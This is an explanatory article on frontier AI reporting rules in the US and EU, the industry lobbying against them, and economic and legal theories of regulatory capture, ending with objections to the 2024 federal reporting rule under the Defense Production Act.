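# Industry lobbying against frontier AI reporting rules, and accusations of regulatory capture

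## What frontier AI reporting rules require and who contests them

Frontier AI reporting rules are laws that require the companies training the most capable AI models, called frontier developers, to tell a government body or the public what they have built, how they tested it and what has gone wrong. The laws usually define these companies by the computing power they use in training, and sometimes also by revenue. Since October 2023 the US federal government, the European Union and several US states have proposed or adopted such rules, and technology companies, investors and trade associations have contested many of them. Critics also accuse large AI companies of regulatory capture, which means steering regulation to serve an industry's interests instead of the public's. Some say these companies seek rules that shut out rivals, while others say they keep the rules weak.

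### Why governments want reports

A company that trains a model knows how much computing power it used, how the model did in safety tests and what its own staff do with the model before release. Officials see little of this unless the company tells them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) calls this an "information deficit between industry and government". As an example, it cites early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots.

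Some companies volunteer the information, but an interest in protecting trade secrets can discourage disclosure. For that reason, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that reporting duties should be quite specific. Even with a legal duty, some incidents can go unreported. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal the next month. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason.

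National security is another motive for reporting rules. When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a federal reporting rule in 2024, it wanted to know whether models could withstand cyberattacks and how far foreign adversaries might misuse them. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House had firmly opposed new AI regulation until then, but it briefly explored government review of such models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

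### From voluntary promises to licences

Early in the debate, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed a graded set of measures, from voluntary disclosure to mandatory reporting and audits, to help regulators see what AI companies are doing. Governments have since tried or considered several other measures.

The lightest rules are voluntary commitments. In May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to assess and manage severe risks. No regulator can fine a company for falling short of them, and compliance has been poor. CSIS cites a tracker on which Anthropic got a B– for keeping the commitments and the other leading developers got a C or worse.

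California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to comply with it. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to a California Assembly analysis, so each developer decides what its framework requires.

Under the same California law, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). If someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report the incident within 24 hours to an authority such as the police.

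Some information goes only to an agency. About every three months, large developers in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law provides a confidential channel for this, according to text reproduced by the law firm Sidley. The duty covers unreleased models, which published reports on product launches do not.

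*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the first US state mandate for outside audits of large AI developers. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state. Skipping the audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe.

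Licensing is the heaviest obligation because a company may not train or release a model without government approval. OpenAI advocated it in 2023. The closest proposal in Congress is a Senate draft that would give the federal government power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This power differs from licensing because officials may never use it, whereas licensing makes every covered release wait for approval.

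The state rules that have become law fall in the middle of this range. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones resembling what companies already did had passed. Much of the argument over capture is about how much of that outcome was due to lobbying and how much to lawmakers' own caution.

### Compute and revenue thresholds

Most of these rules apply only above a compute threshold, a fixed number of computing operations used in training. The US executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26, and California, New York and Illinois kept that figure. The EU chose 10^25, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes is ten times lower.

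In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $104 million. He assumed that Nvidia's H100 chip would perform 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so the run would take about 34.7 million chip-hours, or about two weeks on 100,000 chips. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost about $69 million, and he added half as much again for bugs and failed runs. On the same assumptions, a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would cost about $10 million, and Clark predicted that Europe would end up regulating far more companies than it had expected.

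Training runs of that size were exceptional in early 2024 but no longer are. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, so the US threshold of 10^26 is almost five times as high. By December 2025, Microsoft's largest data centre could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). At that rate, it would perform 10^26 operations in about six days. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. That is roughly seven times the chip-hours in Clark's calculation.

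A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median estimate of 24 for the end of 2026. Yet CSIS, using Epoch's data, could list only three in May 2026.

Part of that gap may reflect missing information. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An earlier Epoch list put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the US threshold, while CSIS's list puts it above. Only the developers can reliably tell which models the rules cover.

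Compute is also only a proxy for danger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) records the complaint that a threshold that can't be updated may cover routine development and miss small models that become worryingly capable through efficient training. The EU lets its AI Office designate smaller models individually. The three states instead added a revenue test, which addresses a different concern, the burden on small companies. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In California, a smaller company that crosses only the compute threshold must still publish a shorter transparency report and report incidents.

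Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, warns that if membership of a regulatory body determines both who pays and who votes on the rules, established companies will want to draw the membership boundary to suit themselves.

### Who takes part

The frontier developers most active in the American debate are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft and other large technology firms build models, rent out computing power or sell products that rely on someone else's model. Most start-ups fall below the thresholds today, but they and their investors worry that they may not stay there. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, cannot easily control or monitor a model after releasing it.

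Companies also speak through trade associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, urged New York's governor to veto the state's reporting bill in 2025. Tech:NYC, a group Meta co-founded, also opposed the bill. A letter from such a group is weak evidence of what any one member wants. The developers also have their own forum, which included every major frontier company except xAI when Lawfare described it.

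Safety groups generally want stronger duties. When two members of the House of Representatives released a draft federal bill in June 2026, one such group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates criticised the same draft because it would freeze state protections, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Civil-liberties and digital-rights groups have also defended state laws against federal preemption. Agencies such as California's Office of Emergency Services, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU's AI Office receive reports or test models.

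The AI industry is better treated as several participants than as one. The Future of Life Institute, itself a safety group, has compiled the public positions of seven AI companies up to mid-2025, largely from press reports and the companies' own letters. Its topics included SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, and preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

A newer dispute concerns a proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US securities brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the industry runs it under government supervision. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports how other chief executives reacted.

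| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | Federal preemption (2025) | A FINRA for AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Against | Published its own plan for federal rules |
| Google | Against | For | Hassabis proposed it |
| Meta | Against | For | Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea |
| OpenAI | Against | For | Sam Altman praised it |
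| xAI | Elon Musk backed the bill | No public position found | Musk praised it |

No two rows of the table match, and companies' positions also change over time. In 2024 OpenAI argued that outside evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation. Two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the technology lobbyists who fought the Illinois audit requirement, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Companies split partly because a given rule burdens some more than others. Thomas expects that some frontier company will always gain when a particular standard is enforced.

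### Procedural and substantive objections

A procedural objection concerns who makes a rule, under what legal authority or by what process, rather than the rule's cost or usefulness. Companies raised one against the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that accompanies the AI Act. The code calls for outside evaluations of some models, and CSIS reports that companies objected that this went beyond what the Act provides.

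A substantive objection concerns what a rule requires, its cost or its effects. For example, Meta argued in Europe in 2023 that strict duties on general-purpose models would hinder innovation, an objection that would have applied whichever regulator enforced them.

Opponents often object both to who is making the rules and to what the rules require. The trade groups that fought New York's bill said that it might conflict with federal policy and that its restrictions were too broad. A company that makes the first kind of objection may sincerely support a reporting duty but think the wrong body is imposing it, or it may dislike the duty itself and find the procedural argument convenient. One clue is whether it supports a similar duty when the proper authority proposes one.

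### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

CSIS traces most of the events up to June 2026.

- **30 October 2023:** President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, with a reporting requirement for models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
- **May 2024:** Leading AI companies signed the Seoul commitments.
- **June 2024:** The EU enacted its AI Act.
- **11 September 2024:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed detailed federal rules under the executive order.
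- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047.
- **July 2025:** The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's duties.
- **Mid-2025:** Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signed SB 53.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, that state's reporting law.
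- **December 2025:** President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- **4 June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the largest developers twice a year.
- **June 2026:** The White House set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release.
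- **12 June 2026:** The federal government used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, then lifted the restrictions within weeks.
- **6 July 2026:** Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois audit law.
- **July 2026:** The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, joined the federal proposals; Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, sees in it a possible first comprehensive federal framework.
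- **July 2026:** The White House was reviewing a plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's help, for a FINRA-style AI regulator.
- **September 2026:** Senate negotiators were working on the draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.
- **2 December 2026:** Ramzanali and Lenhart described a federal government still relying on laws written for other purposes, while California prepared to designate independent organisations to verify AI risks.

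## What regulatory capture means and how it is supposed to work

Most modern arguments about regulatory capture go back to the Chicago economist George Stigler. According to ProMarket (2022), an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, he and Claire Friedland studied American electricity regulation and found no evidence that it had lowered prices for consumers. Stigler later argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit.

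### Why industries seek regulation and how they get it

Stigler treated regulation as a product that industries demand and politicians supply. Only the state can lawfully coerce people, so a company that wants to force something on its competitors or customers needs the state to do it. He listed four things an industry might ask for: subsidies, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and fixed prices. Subsidies are worth less to existing firms when new firms can enter the industry and claim a share. Stigler therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new major long-distance airline since its creation in 1938.

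It is less obvious why a democracy would agree to this. One of Stigler's examples was the quotas on oil imports, which he said cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. He thought voters would reject the quotas in a direct and informed vote, but they never get such a vote. They vote rarely and on many issues at once, and the quotas cost each of them too little to be worth studying. The oil companies have a lot at stake and follow the subject closely. They can also offer a political party the votes and money it needs, or back the opponent of a politician who refuses them.

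The companies can also organise more easily. Everyone in a group benefits from successful lobbying, even those who contributed nothing, so each member has a reason to leave the work and expense to others. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler adopted a conclusion from the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action, that a small group of producers overcomes this problem more easily than a large public does.

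Stigler tested his theory on state limits on truck weights. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks competed mainly on short routes) and where the roads were better.

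This pattern fits Stigler's theory, but it also fits other explanations. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that states with long rail hauls may have had sparser populations, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people. A legislature concerned only with safety might have set the same limits.

### Voters and rival interests

Stigler thought that industries can lose and that the largest firms do not always benefit most. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily oil input and the largest only 3.8%. He attributed this to small firms having more political strength than their share of the market. Well-organised opponents can also delay or block what an industry wants.

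In 1976 another Chicago economist, Sam Peltzman, turned Stigler's argument into a mathematical model and gave consumers a larger part in it. The official in his model wants as much political support as possible from everyone with an interest in the regulation. If the official sets a price, raising it wins support from producers but loses support among consumers, who also vote. The official therefore stops where a further increase would lose as much support as it gained. The resulting price is higher than it would be under competition but lower than a monopolist would choose.

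Stigler's theory needed this kind of correction. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, removing the kind of entry barriers that he expected industries to obtain and keep. Governments also adopted extensive environmental and consumer rules that industry had opposed, as Carrigan and Coglianese note.

### When a costly rule helps an established firm

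A company may support a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs requires no initial loss, because the rivals cut their output and the dominant firm can immediately raise its price or gain market share. The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge for its existing output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. A mandatory product standard, for example, may exclude rivals at almost no cost to a firm that already meets it.

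Compliance costs usually do not depend on how much a firm sells. If a rule costs every firm a fixed amount F, the average cost of a firm with output q rises by F/q. A firm with a tenth of another's output therefore bears ten times the extra cost per unit, which is why people often say that regulation favours large companies.

But the large company has to pay F too. A fixed cost does not change the cost of supplying one more customer, so a small rival that stays in business has no new reason to raise its price or sell less. The large company gains only if the rule makes a rival leave the market or keeps a new one from entering.

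Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, work out when this is worthwhile. Let π(n) be each firm's profit, before fixed costs, when n similar firms compete. If the rule removes one of them, the established firm gains overall when

π(n − 1) − π(n) > F

The left side is the extra profit from having one fewer competitor, and F is what the firm pays to get it. The established firm loses money if the rule is so cheap that no competitor leaves, or so expensive that F exceeds the extra profit. Between these two levels, raising everyone's fixed costs can be profitable even for a firm whose own costs rise more than its rivals'. Hviid and Olczak therefore advise governments to be careful when a company appears to argue against its own interests.

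Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the term entry-barrier capture for regulation that favours established firms over new ones. In a possible example from the 1970s, brand-name drug makers in the United States lobbied for rules that would put generic drug makers at a disadvantage, according to earlier research that Hviid and Olczak describe.

A rule that exempts small firms adds nothing to their costs, so it gives them no reason to leave the market, while the established firm still pays F. If all its actual and potential rivals are exempt, the established firm is worse off by F. It could still benefit if a rival that threatens it is just above the exemption limit or is growing fast enough to cross it.

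Some evidence suggests that medium-sized firms carry the heaviest regulatory burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) estimated the share of American firms' wage bills that went to staff who dealt with regulation, and found it was about 40% higher at firms with around 500 employees than at small or large ones. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* gives fixed costs, lighter rules for small firms and uneven enforcement as possible reasons.

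An exemption may also give a small company a reason not to grow. If the size limit is sharp, the exemption might still protect established companies from rivals that would otherwise have expanded, though less than a rule that drives those rivals out. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* recommends withdrawing the relief gradually as a firm grows.

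Evidence across industries suggests that large firms sometimes gain from regulation. Singla's *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* found that when regulatory costs rose, sales, employment and profitability fell at small firms and rose at large ones. It also found that large firms opposed regulation in general but pushed for rules that hurt small firms. This is compatible with Trebbi and Zhang's result, because a large firm can spend heavily on compliance and still gain if it loses some competitors. A lobbying model described in ProMarket similarly predicts that firms in one industry may want opposite things from the same rule. These findings don't show who would gain from a particular rule, because that depends on its costs and exemptions.

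### Capture that weakens rules

Companies can also use their influence to get rid of regulation. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when organised firms make a rule, or its enforcement, weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. They think most recent complaints about capture are of this type, whereas Stigler and earlier writers worried mainly about entry barriers.

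Carpenter and Moss give an example of plausible capture from mortgage lending. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the federal savings institutions and national banks they supervised. The lenders escaped the state rules without any state having to repeal them. However, the rulings alone do not show that the banks brought them about.

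Firms may find it easier to unite behind weaker rules than behind entry barriers, because weaker rules cut costs for most of them, while an entry barrier helps some at the expense of others. Carpenter and Moss also think deregulation by an agency is more likely to be capture than deregulation by a legislature, because voters can approve or punish legislators' decisions in repeated elections.

Companies can obtain either result in several ways. The familiar ones are campaign money and the prospect of a later job in the industry, but companies can also threaten an official with political or legal retaliation. Two other methods influence what officials know and how they think.

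The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term information capture for cases where companies gain control over a rule by supplying more technical material than the agency and other groups can process. American agencies cannot simply ignore this material, because they risk losing in court if they don't answer significant comments on a proposed rule. Public-interest groups with small staffs may drop out of the process. When Wagner and two colleagues studied the Environmental Protection Agency's limits on toxic air pollutants, they found that industry had far more contact with the agency than public-interest groups did, much of it before the agency published its proposals.

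Officials often want to do the right thing, so an industry that supplies most of their facts can change a rule without offering anyone a reward. One reply to Stigler in ProMarket argues that it nearly always matters whether regulators believe a rule will have good consequences, so researchers should find out where those beliefs come from. But agencies need some facts that only the industry has, and a technical comment may be long because the subject is difficult.

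The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for regulators coming to share an industry's assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing. Using financial regulation before the 2007–2009 crisis as his example, Kwak argued that regulators are more open to the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially, and that bankers had all three advantages. Regulators who already believed that financial markets largely regulated themselves were easily persuaded not to restrict new products.

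The idea is older than the term. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. He expected the commission, as it grew older, to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. As Carpenter and Moss point out, it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

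Cultural capture is particularly hard to prove because a regulator may agree with an industry for good reasons. Carpenter and Moss would still require evidence that the shared view harmed the public and that firms had set out to spread it for their own benefit.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance he called "bootleggers and Baptists". In the American South, Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups did not have to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to support politicians who did.

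A bootlegger makes money from Sunday closing whether or not it reduces drunkenness, so his support is very little evidence of whether the law is good. Even so, people often use the story to discredit a rule by pointing to the company that profits from it. The bootlegger's support is a reason to check the law's details, since he may have asked for provisions that help him and do nothing for sobriety. Similarly, a company may fight a rule for selfish reasons and still be right that the rule is bad.

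Regulatory capture is easy to infer wrongly. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that once large textile firms complied with workplace limits on cotton dust, which damages workers' lungs, they stopped asking for changes to the limits. He presumed that the firms now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also survive through inertia, because American political institutions make change difficult, or because the public supports it. Even if Viscusi was right about the firms' motives, the limits could still have protected workers. Carrigan and Coglianese similarly criticize Stigler for assuming, without showing, that private and public interests conflicted.

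### Competing definitions

In *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013), Yackee complains that scholars, politicians and the media constantly use the idea of regulatory capture without a clear definition or a common way to identify it. Philip Wallach calls it "a rather undisciplined political idea" in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book.

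In *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó (2006) distinguishes a broad meaning of capture from a narrow one. In the broad sense, capture is the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, from taxes to foreign policy. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them.

Neither the broad nor the narrow meaning fits the dispute over AI reporting rules very well. Under the broad meaning, every amendment a company wins is capture, so the word means no more than influence. The narrow meaning would exclude almost the whole dispute, because frontier developers are not regulated monopolies and much of the dispute has been over bills in legislatures.

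Carpenter and Moss offer a definition between the two. They say capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Under this definition, capture can affect laws as well as agency decisions, and it can strengthen or weaken regulation. Other special interests, such as labour unions, can also capture a rule.

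### Three conditions for diagnosing capture

Carpenter and Moss derive three conditions from this definition, which Carpenter develops in a separate chapter. A person who claims that capture has occurred should:

1. state what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute and might show to be wrong;
2. show that policy shifted away from that and toward what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry acted intentionally to produce the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

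The first condition is the most debatable. Some people define the public interest as what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, and others define it by weighing costs and benefits. Carpenter and Moss insist that critics choose a definition, so that readers can see which standard the policy has failed, but they do not choose one themselves.

The second condition requires a comparison with some other policy. Finding a company that benefits is not enough, because every regulation makes somebody better off. The economist Roger Noll warned that a search for winners is therefore "virtually certain to succeed".

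The third condition is usually the hardest to meet, and many claims of capture skip it. A motive does not satisfy it, and a meeting with officials does so only if there is reason to think the meeting changed something. Even the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's own example, falls short. Carpenter and Moss consider it perhaps the nearest thing to a full demonstration of capture in the United States, but they find the proof that the airlines caused the board's policy "elusive", even though a Justice Department official complained to a Senate hearing in 1975 that regulatory agencies had generally favoured the companies they regulated.

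A standard this high will miss some real cases, since companies do not always leave records of their intentions. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they believe false diagnoses of capture are much more common. Their standard suits scholars who want to establish causes, but a legislator deciding whether to trust an industry's proposal may reasonably act on weaker evidence, as long as nobody presents the suspicion as a finding.

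The conditions also separate capture from ordinary lobbying, such as testifying, drafting amendments, funding campaigns or warning that a bill will not work. If a company persuades legislators to correct a technical mistake, it has influenced the law and may have improved it. If it campaigns for a harmful change and loses, it has attempted capture at most. If legislators had already decided to weaken the bill for their own reasons, the company's lobbying did not cause the result.

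Capture can also be partial. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces a regulation's benefits but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or entirely replaced. Stigler's followers often responded to a finding of capture by calling for deregulation. That makes little sense for corrosive capture, where the industry has obtained weaker rules and the public would need stronger ones.

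## Procedural objections: the 2024 federal reporting rule

The first US attempt at a reporting rule for frontier AI developers came from President Biden rather than Congress. Its fiercest critics argued that he had stretched a Korean War law to regulate a civilian industry. Groups representing the companies that would have had to report mostly raised other objections.

### What the order and the proposed rule required

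Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) required the Commerce Secretary to collect information from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. The order defined these models as general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

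The order drew its authority from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Presidents typically use it to make manufacturers fill government contracts first, and sometimes to pay for extra production capacity. The reporting clause relied on section 705, a less familiar provision that lets the president collect information.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and surveys defence-related industries. In January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed to make the reporting regular, in a notice in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have had to notify BIS if, within the next six months, it planned to:

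- train a model using more than 10^26 operations, or
- acquire, build or come into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and fast network links (over 300 gigabits per second) between its machines.

A cluster at the cluster threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training is slower. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which BIS planned to handle in a separate survey.

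Notifications would be due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. BIS would then send questions about the company's training plans, its security measures, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. BIS could add other topics. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to add to an answer that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to reply to requests for clarification. A company with nothing new to declare would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

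BIS estimated that all this would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. It thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced. With 15 companies, the estimate comes to 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) treated 333 hours as the most BIS expected any company to spend, but it is the average for 15 companies. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

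The Chamber's members thought the estimate was too low because a report would need work from engineers, model testers, lawyers and the staff who forecast customers' demand for computing. The Chamber offered no alternative figure. If BIS's estimate was ten times too low, each of 15 companies would need about 3,300 hours, less than two full-time employees work in a year. The cost would be small compared with that of a training run at the threshold, which Clark estimates at around $100 million, although some of the work would fall on specialists whom the companies would rather use elsewhere.

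### Companies without defence contracts

The fullest legal attack came before BIS published its proposal. Chilson (2024) heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson told a House subcommittee that the DPA exists to help the government obtain what it needs for defence, but that Biden was using it to demand confidential documents from companies that might have no government contracts.

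He accepted that section 705 was probably the relevant provision. But the government had mostly used it for "industrial base assessments", which help officials decide where to spend money on extra capacity. He argued that the AI order would not expand capacity and might discourage production. He also saw no shortage to correct, since the order described AI as advancing rapidly.

Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024) made a similar complaint to another House subcommittee that month in *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*. They quoted a letter from 20 state attorneys general, who wrote that the DPA allows the government to promote and prioritize production, "not to gatekeep and regulate emerging technologies".

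BIS answered by citing the text of section 705 of the DPA, which lets the president obtain information from "any person", including people without government contracts. The information must be necessary or appropriate, in the president's discretion, to the administration of the DPA. That limit is loose, because the law's definition of national defence includes homeland security, energy production and space.

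BIS also made the connection to defence production that Chilson had said was missing. It wrote that makers of military aircraft, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need frontier models to stay competitive. BIS said officials therefore had to know how many companies could build such models, in case the government needed to stimulate development, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military products.

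Those reasons resemble the ones for a traditional industrial survey. The request for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon fits that pattern less easily, because it concerns public safety at least as much as supply. BIS argued that the results would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counteract such dangers.

The proposal was also new, as BIS's supporters admitted, because it would have collected information indefinitely, for purposes that could change. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, explains that earlier surveys were usually one-off studies, including one that BIS made of the AI industry in 1994. Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, found nothing in the DPA to forbid the new approach. He cites former federal judge Jamie Baker, who called the section 705 authority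 strong but predicted in 2021 that using it on AI companies would cause controversy.

BIS had the better argument on the wording of the law. It is less clear that Congress, which wrote the law with tanks and steel in mind, would have wanted the power used this way, and no court settled the matter.

### The need for an emergency

Chilson also argued that the DPA is an emergency power and that there was no emergency, because recent progress in AI continued a trend of several decades. The order did not identify an emergency or say when it would end, and its "ongoing" duties suggested that the administration expected no end. He thought ordinary legislation should deal with most of the harms the order listed, such as fraud and discrimination. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, took up the point about emergency powers in its formal comment on the BIS rule.

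BIS did not answer this objection directly in its notice. It relied on the text of section 705, and the passages it quoted do not require an emergency. Bullock adds that presidents of both parties have used the DPA for decades for purposes outside defence production. They used it to supply natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis, and to block acquisitions that would have given Chinese companies stakes in American semiconductor firms.

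Schmidt and Kimbrell, who work for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, see that sort of history as the problem, and object to the DPA's use for baby formula, heat pumps and solar panel components. Past practice shows how presidents have understood the DPA, but they have an obvious interest in interpreting their own powers broadly.

Still, Schmidt and Kimbrell's own proposals weaken the legal version of the objection. They want Congress to tighten the DPA's definitions so that it covers only defence, and to make presidential determinations under it expire after 30 days unless Congress approves them. They also concede that the statute's broad definition of national defence leaves it open to abuse. These changes would be much less necessary if the DPA already applied only in emergencies, so their case is more convincing as an argument for amending the law than as an interpretation of it.

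### Authorisation by Congress

The broadest objection was constitutional. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and Chilson pointed out that Congress had 78 active AI-related bills. He argued that if Congress chose to proceed slowly, the president could not regulate first by citing the DPA in general terms.

BIS answered that Congress had already given the president this power through the DPA. The president had delegated the relevant authority to the Commerce Department in an earlier executive order, and the department had passed it on to BIS.

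The underlying disagreement was about how specific Congress has to be when it authorises rules like this one. A president who can rely on broad words in an old statute can impose duties on industries that Congress never considered. But if each new technology needs its own statute, the government may go years without information that only the companies have. Bullock supported the BIS rule but wrote that in an ideal world Congress would pass a law explicitly authorising such a system.

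### Keeping the reports confidential

The reports would have described unreleased models, the security around them and the dangerous abilities testers had found, so a leak could have helped a competitor or an attacker.

BIS replied that the DPA already protected this information. Section 705 prohibits its publication unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. BIS acknowledged that the reports would be extremely sensitive and asked the public how to collect and store them.

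The trade groups wanted more safeguards for the reports. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked BIS to write its security protocols into the rule and to exempt the reports explicitly from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) was particularly worried about email. SIIA (2024) pointed out that if a company encrypted an attachment and sent the password in a second message, an intruder who got into the inbox would have both. It suggested a secure online portal modelled on another federal agency's.

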